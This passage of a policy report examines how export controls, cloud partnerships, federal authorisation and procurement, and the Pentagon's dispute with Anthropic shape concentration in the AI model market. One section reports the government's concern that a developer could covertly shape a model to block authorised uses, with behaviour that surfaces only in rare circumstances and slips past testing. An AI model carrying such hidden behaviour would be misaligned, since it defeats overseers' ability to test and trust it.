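
The regulation's other main restriction is on renting computing power. The Bureau said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that such access could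 raise China's available computing power by at least 60% in 2026.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about a year to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

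A cloud with only 500 H100s can't cross the threshold. A hyperscaler can cross it even if none of its data centres does so alone, because the rule counts linked data centres together. In this respect the rule is harder on large clouds, though they also have more sites across which to separate restricted customers from the rest. Data centres that were already supplying restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

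The American AI Exports Program, a separate policy that President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, could favour certain models directly. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The federal government can help finance the packages it selects. A ministry that buys a package chooses its cloud and its models together. A small cloud provider can join a group, but it needs partners to offer a complete package.

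Congress may soon change the export rules again. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the Bureau clear authority over remote access. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, one of which has its own remote-access provisions. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None had become law by 5 December.

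The Chip Security Act matters most for clouds outside China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which would require a way to verify whether an exported chip has been diverted, such as location checks or periodic on-site audits. The requirement applies to covered chips in any foreign country, so an American hyperscaler's data centre in Malaysia would face the same requirement as a local competitor's, with no exemption based on nationality. The larger company could, however, spread the cost over more chips.

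### From a favoured cloud to a favoured model

An advantage for Amazon's cloud matters for monoculture only if it also steers customers towards particular models. Investment in model developers is one way this can happen. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

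For example, a cloud provider might invest $1 billion in a developer and require it to spend $600 million of that on the provider's services. Most of the investment would then return as sales. The provider earns a margin on those sales, so it can offer a developer better terms than an investor with no data centres to fill. The commission's staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and raise the cost of switching cloud providers. The study did not find that anyone had broken the law.

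When chips are scarce, a cloud provider also has a reason to supply a developer it partly owns before an independent start-up. Export privileges increase the advantage of connected developers abroad. If American providers in Malaysia have chips while local ones are waiting for licences, developers with good connections to the American providers can serve Malaysian customers sooner.

Hosting agreements can limit which clouds offer a model. For years, Microsoft's Azure was the only large cloud that could sell OpenAI's closed models through its own service. The two companies changed their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI may now offer its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products normally still reach Azure first.

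This change weakens the link between a favoured cloud and a favoured model. A hospital on Amazon's cloud can use OpenAI's models without taking on Microsoft as a supplier, and OpenAI can keep serving some customers if Azure fails. But it also makes it easier for more hospitals to choose the same model, so they may depend less on one host but more on one developer.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace of models that customers can add to an existing cloud contract. A bank that has already approved Amazon's security and billing can try one of these models in an afternoon, whereas a model sold elsewhere may need months of review. The marketplaces include competitors' models and open-weight ones, so a bank can choose among many models and still depend on one cloud for all of them.

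Compute rules did not create these arrangements. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, well before the Diffusion Rule or any compute threshold for training. The rules can make a large cloud a more valuable partner, particularly in countries where it gets chips more easily, but this does not show that they tie models to clouds.

### Fewer hosts and newer clouds

Defenders of these rules reply that vetting a few large hosts is cheaper and safer. Heim and colleagues note that there are far fewer clouds able to host frontier AI than there are banks, which already perform similar checks on their customers. Large hosts can also afford better security. Security is a good reason to demand high standards from whoever holds the most valuable models, but those standards need not favour providers by size or nationality. A regulator could approve any cloud that passes the same audit, and let small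 clouds meet part of it by renting space in a certified data centre.

Newer specialist clouds, sometimes called neoclouds, have also grown quickly. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, which shows that a newcomer could get chips and large customers while American export controls were in force. This is much weaker evidence about the rules that worry small clouds most, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and the general know-your-customer duty never took effect. Most of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue came from Microsoft, so many users of its machines were still a hyperscaler's customers.

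Nvidia has its own reason to support neoclouds, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design chips that compete with its own. It has invested in CoreWeave and supplied it with scarce chips. But at the end of November 2026, Faisal reports, Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for American government audits. A neocloud that objects can look for another chip supplier, but it would have to give up the Nvidia hardware on which most neoclouds built their business.

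## How governments authorise and buy AI

Government purchases also affect which AI models people rely on. Before buying an AI service, a US agency must establish that the service is secure and approve it for the agency's own systems. Large suppliers can bear the delay and expense more easily than small ones, much as they can with compute rules. However, none of these steps depends on how much compute went into the model.

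### From application to use

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, sets the security standard for cloud services that federal agencies use. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, runs it. Suppose a start-up sells an assistant that summarises disability claims and wants the Department of Veterans Affairs to use it. Under the traditional process:

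1. The start-up finds an agency willing to sponsor its application.
2. It documents its security controls and pays an independent assessor to test them. The middle of FedRAMP's three levels, Moderate, has 323 controls.
3. An official at the sponsoring agency accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP reviews the file and lists the service in a public catalogue.
4. Other agencies can reuse the file, but an official at each one must still sign an authorization for that agency's systems.
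5. The agency buys the service, often through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts with terms negotiated in advance.

The security review covers areas such as encryption, access and the response to break-ins. A service can pass even if its model summarises claims badly, so twenty agencies' approval of the same assistant is not evidence that its summaries are accurate.

The traditional process was slow. According to FedRAMP (2025), by mid-2024 the programme had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review. It was completing fewer than 50 a year, so the backlog amounted to at least a year and a half of work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in January 2024 that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

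FedRAMP began a faster authorization route called 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks, and its first pilot did not require a sponsoring agency. In August, GSA (2025) reported that FedRAMP authorizations, which had taken over a year on average, now took about five weeks. FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations in the fiscal year to July, more than double the previous year's total. Only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then, so most of the improvement came from handling traditional applications faster. The five weeks seem to cover the government's review but not the months a company may spend preparing for it.

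Later in August, FedRAMP gave priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) require a service to have business features such as single sign-on, keep each customer's data separate, be available through GSA's schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It must also have demand from at least five of the 24 largest agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The first service on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise, for which OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November.

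The demand requirement is hard on newcomers. A company normally wins government customers after it is authorized, but here it needs interest from five large agencies to be authorized quickly. OpenAI could easily show that interest because many federal workers already knew ChatGPT. The start-up with the claims assistant might have one enthusiastic agency, and its product may be too specialised to count as a general conversational service. Even if the product qualified, a Low authorization would rarely let it handle medical records, because it covers only information whose exposure would do limited harm.

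### Selling through an authorised cloud

A model developer can avoid much of this work by selling through a cloud that already has an authorization. The cloud provider has already documented its buildings, hardware, networks and staff checks. If the provider adds the model to its own service, the government mainly has to review the addition. If the developer builds its own service on that cloud, it inherits the cloud's controls and has to document only the parts it runs itself.

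Suppliers advertise this advantage. Curran, writing for the government technology site MeriTalk, quotes the head of stackArmor, which sells compliance tools, as saying that its product on Google's cloud helps reduce the time and cost of authorization. The executive has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is real, and Anthropic's Claude models reached the Pentagon through it. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later dispute with the government, records that the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, through partners' platforms since March 2025. That June, Claude received authorization at FedRAMP's High level and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work.

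A small developer that cannot afford its own High authorization can sell to government agencies through Amazon or Google. The agency has more models to choose from but depends on one cloud for all of them, as with the cloud marketplaces.

Even fewer companies can supply AI for classified work. Staff and premises need clearances, and the model has to run on isolated networks where its developer cannot see users' questions or fix problems remotely. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Few cloud providers can host classified work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that extends to classified data. A developer with no relationship with any of the four would have great difficulty supplying a model for classified work.

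Analyses of what causes concentration should distinguish security authorization from compute rules. FedRAMP dates from 2011, long before any compute threshold, and applies equally to models of all sizes. Repealing every threshold would still leave a start-up with 323 controls to meet, and speeding up FedRAMP would not help a Malaysian cloud provider waiting for an export licence. Only the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule combined the two, through its FedRAMP High requirement.

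### Dollar offers and shared platforms

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates with suppliers for the whole government instead of leaving each agency to make its own deal. In August 2025, GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their assistants for $1 per agency for a year. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

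These are promotional prices. At an ordinary business price of perhaps $30 a month per person, an agency with 10,000 employees would pay $3.6 million a year. A large company can treat that as the cost of acquiring a customer, but a small competitor cannot give it away to dozens of agencies. By the time the offer ends, staff have learned the product and built their routines around it. However, several competing companies made these offers, so an agency could accept more than one for a few dollars in total.

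GSA also opened USAi, a shared platform on which agencies could try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A common platform makes models easier to compare and switch between. It also lets whoever runs it withdraw a model from every agency on the platform at once.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its roughly three million military, civilian and contractor staff access to AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

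Neither contract lists nor the inventories that agencies publish show how many models agencies use. The inventories count uses, and a hundred uses may all run on the same model. The California ruling gives a partial picture for one supplier. In early 2026, thirteen civilian departments and agencies, including the Treasury, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, suspended, blocked or began removing Claude or work that used it.

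### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

They did so because of a disagreement over two clauses in a contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. In autumn 2025, while they were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

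Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for one.

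In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense), ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

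The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he issued the formal designation, in two letters under two different laws, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. (The export controls that took two Claude models offline in June were a separate action.)

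Congress wrote the older of the two laws in 2010 to protect military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or subvert its design to spy on or disrupt it. The designation keeps a supplier out of certain sensitive purchases. The Northern District of California found nothing in that law that lets the Secretary stop other agencies from using a product, or defence contractors from using it in unrelated work.

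Civilian agencies nevertheless acted within hours or days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" while it was disabling Claude, which suggests it had no full list of what depended on the model.

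Contractors had a harder job, because many had built Claude into products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer what they offered the government and lacked clear guidance on products that Claude had only helped to create. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

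### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March, because different courts hear challenges to designations under the 2010 law and the 2018 procurement law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law, but the government could still choose other suppliers. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported at the time.

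Judge Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She pointed to the Pentagon's conduct as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarises the majority's answer to the free-speech claim, which was that Anthropic was designated because it refused contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised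 uses, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The technical disagreement is about when a supplier could interfere. Michael warned in his original memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change, and upgrading means replacing it. The government then stressed the risk that Anthropic might secretly shape a future model before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, but tests could miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

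That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. If distrust after a failed negotiation is enough, other suppliers have reason to worry. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, reflected this fear in the title of its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

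As of early December, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, but Judge Lin's ruling prevents civilian agencies from carrying out the president's order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own wording supports a narrower reading of the law. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

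In the meantime, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor that sells to both the Pentagon and hospitals might do so to avoid maintaining two versions of its software. The designation can therefore reduce the choice of models outside defence, even though neither law requires it.

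### What the dispute shows about dependence

The Pentagon had at least four model suppliers under contract, but Anthropic was the only one supplying models on classified networks, according to index.vn, a news site of uncertain reliability. If that is right, the Pentagon depended on a single supplier for its most sensitive work. Hegseth's actions are consistent with this. He threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and when he expelled the company he required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

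The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model while it was trying to remove the older ones. After the company announced Mythos in April, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it, according to news reports cited in the California ruling. Other suppliers could replace Claude as an office assistant, but the government evidently did not consider them equivalent for finding weaknesses in software.

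Supporters of the designation also cite this dependence. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty when the mission depends on it. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. Thayer's worry is legitimate, but a second supplier on the classified networks would have reduced it without any designation. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

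A new supplier restores some variety of models but not of contract terms, because Hegseth's January order requires every supplier to accept any lawful use. The episode also shows that agencies using the same model can all lose it because of a decision by their own government. In February 2026, one instruction from the president led more than a dozen agencies to block Claude or start removing it within about a week, even though Claude had no outage. For an agency that relied on Claude alone, that decision was as great a risk as Anthropic going bankrupt.

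### Rules against lock-in

Corrigan lists government purchasing among the tools that could keep the AI market competitive. The main American rule is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to cover contracts from that autumn. It directs agencies to seek terms that let them move their data and, where possible, their models elsewhere, that require suppliers to pass on knowledge of how a system works, and that make prices transparent. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent.

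With such terms, an agency that had to drop Claude in a week could have kept its documents, instructions and test questions and tried them on another model, though it would still have had some rebuilding to do. But the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, where the Pentagon's dependence seems to have been greatest. Its protections also depend on what each agency negotiates in each contract, and agencies have little leverage over a supplier that charges them only a dollar.

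The European Union instead puts the duty on suppliers by law. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services, including public bodies of any size, a right to switch supplier without having to negotiate for it. A supplier can demand at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching. However, the right covers only moving data and other digital assets, so the customer still has to make its software work with the new model.

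Britain buys AI in a way that has preserved some flexibility. Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, has used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government pays for these models as it uses them, through existing cloud contracts, so officials can change models without a new purchase. Changing cloud provider is harder. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year.

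## How concentrated the market is, and how much compute rules contribute

A few companies hold most of the market for AI models and most of the chips that run them, but the leading model company has lost a good deal of market share since 2023. Most of the causes of concentration have nothing to do with regulation. Export controls have probably shifted some computing power towards American companies. There is no good evidence yet that training thresholds have had any effect.

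### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so large companies count for more. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give $1{,}600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3{,}000$. If the company with 40% bought the one with 10%, the index would rise to 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. In December 2023 the American competition authorities lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

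Measured concentration depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or spending. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models, found that Anthropic handled 32% of its tokens in June 2026 but took 61% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's share alone therefore adds about 1,000 points to a concentration index based on tokens and 3,700 to one based on spending.

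Spending better indicates which companies can afford to build the next model. Token counts are more relevant to monoculture because they show how much each model is used, but they are still a poor guide. They don't reflect the importance of the task, and an AI agent that rereads a long file fifty times uses far more tokens than a bank uses to refuse a loan. Customer counts overlap because many companies use more than one provider. In a survey by the venture-capital firm a16z, 44% of large companies used Anthropic's models in production, and The Decoder reports that 78% used OpenAI's, so at least 22% used both.

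### Chips, clouds and models

The table gives recent figures for three layers. The chip estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a related Epoch AI analysis. The cloud shares are Synergy Research Group's, as reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The figures for business customers come from two competing surveys, one by a16z and one by Menlo Ventures (2025), both summarised by Aigazine. The index values are calculated from the published shares.

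| What is counted | Largest shares | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power owned, end of 2025 | Google 25%; Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together 71% | At least 1,150 |
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,350 |
| Business use of models, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, Meta 8% | 2,800 |
| Business spending on models (a16z) | OpenAI 56% | At least 3,100 |

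The five largest owners of AI chips held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024, so their share has grown. But a company can own chips without controlling the AI models that run on them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran older kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems. OpenAI, probably the largest user among the developers, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, roughly a third of what Google owned.

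The cloud figures cover websites, databases and everything else that companies rent, so they are weak evidence about AI alone. They also show that the HHI can fall when customers depend on the same few companies almost as much as before. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 62% of the market in late 2025 and 61% a year later, but their contribution to the HHI fell by more than 100 points because Google grew while Amazon shrank.

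The two business surveys disagree about which company leads. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, puts Anthropic first, and a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, puts OpenAI first. The disagreement matters little for concentration, since both results are far above 1,800. But both surveys are about a year old, and shares in this market can change quickly. Menlo Ventures had earlier estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025.

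*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds the same trend across the whole model market. Between early 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Du calls the result moderately concentrated, but that label relies on the old limit of 2,500. The paper's main datasets cover prices and the models themselves, not sales, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

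### The rise of open-weight models

Open-weight models have gained even faster, at least among software developers. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) describes a marketplace where developers use one connection to access models from dozens of companies. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These shares imply that closed-model tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average as open-weight ones.

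*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports a shift in the same direction at Vercel, where open-weight models rose from 29% of tokens in June to 56% in August and from under 4% of spending to 14%.

The open-weight share of all AI use is almost certainly much lower. MIT Sloan reports an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 1% of the world's spending on running models in 2025. Its customers chose it because they wanted to switch between models, and its data exclude ChatGPT's users and large companies with negotiated contracts. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of such figures, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

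The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and several of them often offer the same open-weight model. When they do, customers of different hosts are exposed to the same model's weaknesses.

### Why AI markets concentrate without regulation

The standard economic argument comes from Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little. If $F$ is the cost of training, $q$ the number of answers sold and $c$ the cost of producing each answer, then

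$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

Suppose training costs $100 million, each answer costs one cent to produce, and customers want 10 billion answers. One company can supply them all at an average cost of two cents. If two companies split the market equally, each has to pay for training, so the average rises to three cents, and with three companies it rises to four.

Vipra and Korinek also describe other advantages of size. A company can adapt one model to many industries for much less than it would cost to train a separate model for each. Large technology companies hold emails, searches and documents that a newcomer cannot easily get. Few engineers know how to build a leading model, and most of them already work for the leaders, so a newcomer has to outbid their employers. Established companies can also bundle a model with cloud services or office software that customers already buy.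 Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, because these cost less to train and more engineers have the skills to build them.

They were largely right about competition behind the frontier, but no monopoly has emerged at the top. Growth in demand is probably one reason. If customers in the example wanted a trillion answers instead of 10 billion, five equal companies would have average costs of 1.05 cents, against 1.01 for a monopolist, a difference too small to drive anyone out. But training costs have grown as well. If training cost $10 billion, the average cost per answer would again be two cents for a monopolist and six for five equal companies.

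Cheaper methods have also let companies follow the leaders at a fraction of the cost. Du puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million. The Chinese company paid about the same for each operation but needed less than a hundredth as many. (The DeepSeek figure leaves out research and failed experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend.)

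Leading models have also lost share quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the weekly revenue of model versions on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. Counting from four weeks after launch, a typical leading version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and had about 4% of that share left after a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The decline was fastest in programming, and there was no decline in translation. Large companies that have tested and approved a model probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

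This turnover is a good sign for competition but much less reassuring about monoculture. In a typical week, the ten best-selling versions still took 88% of paid revenue on the marketplace. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a growing number of firms used several models, but that most still did the bulk of their work with one. If customers keep moving together from one favourite to the next, a flaw in the current favourite can reach most of them even in a very competitive market.

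### The market after Europe's privacy law

No AI rule has yet been in force long enough for a good before-and-after study. The nearest substitute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) compares the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date.

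One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, and the HHI of the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, both changes had faded in the market as a whole, but not among advertising vendors, whom regulators watched most closely. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) and found a similar pattern. Vendors of all sizes lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share.

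The effect on new products may have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit the store and halved the entry of new ones.

The vendor studies suggest how compute rules could concentrate the market even if small developers are exempt. Websites dropped small vendors partly because a well-known supplier looked like the safer legal choice. A hospital's lawyers might likewise favor a model whose developer has published a safety framework and passed an audit, and advise against a small developer exempt from both requirements.

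The comparison is weaker on costs. The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app studios, while compute thresholds exempt nearly all but the largest developers. A fall in entry like the one among apps would therefore be surprising, except perhaps among developers close to the EU's lower threshold, for whom fixed compliance costs are the greatest burden.

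### Credit-rating agencies and the crisis of 2008

The American credit-rating agencies show what can happen when official recognition and shared errors combine. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with triple-A as the safest grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, began using these grades in its capital rules for securities firms, but accepted only those from agencies it recognised. It recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch at once and only a handful of others over the next 25 years, without publishing clear criteria. Mergers absorbed the newcomers, and by the end of 2000 only the original three were left, as Lawrence White recounts in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010).

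Other regulators relied on the same list, so many banks, insurers and pension funds had to pay attention to the three agencies' grades whether they trusted them or not. Before 2008, all three gave triple-A grades to large numbers of securities built from American mortgages. Their models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's alone gave triple-A grades to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those graded triple-A in 2006, 83% later lost the grade. Institutions that had bought different securities from different banks had all relied on the same mistaken assumption about house prices.

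Official recognition is only part of the explanation. The three agencies were already dominant before 1975, and securities issuers paid for their own ratings, which gave every agency a reason to be generous. More competition might even have made ratings less accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), compared industries in which Fitch had gained more or less ground on its two larger rivals. Where Fitch gained more, the rivals' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, yet the three agencies still issue more than 90% of the ratings in use.

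Unlike the SEC's policy, which created demand for the recognised rating agencies, compute thresholds don't oblige a hospital or a bank to buy a model from a company above the threshold. Government lists of approved AI services are more like the SEC's policy, because government agencies have to choose from them.

The closest parallel may be the independent verification organisations in the bills before Congress. Like the rating agencies, they would need official recognition, and the companies they assess would hire them. If they also used similar tests, they could share blind spots, as the agencies did.

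### What compute rules have contributed

Compute thresholds cannot have caused the market's concentration in 2023, because none was in force. Du's index peaked in early 2023 and had fallen by more than half by early 2026, when the EU's duties had applied for about half a year and California's had just begun.

This does not show that thresholds are harmless, since the index might have fallen further without them. An effect as large as the GDPR's would be hard to detect, because a 17% rise would take an index of 2,000 only to 2,340, while the index has fallen by about 2,500 points since 2023. A proper test would need a comparison group. Researchers could compare how many new models developers offer in the EU and elsewhere, or check whether training runs bunch just below $10^{25}$ FLOP. No such study seems to exist yet.

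The case is stronger for export controls, which the United States has applied to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. If they would have owned 15% without the controls, and everyone else's share would have been proportionally smaller, the five largest American owners would have held about 64% instead of 71%. The 15% is a guess, and China's own policies also affect which chips its companies buy. Still, export controls could plausibly account for several percentage points of concentration in chips, though not for most of it.

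Although the same controls concentrated computing power, they may have given American and European customers more models to choose from. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba developed many of the leading open-weight models while the controls were in force. A company short of chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less computing power. It also has a reason to publish its models, because customers abroad can then run them on other companies' hardware.

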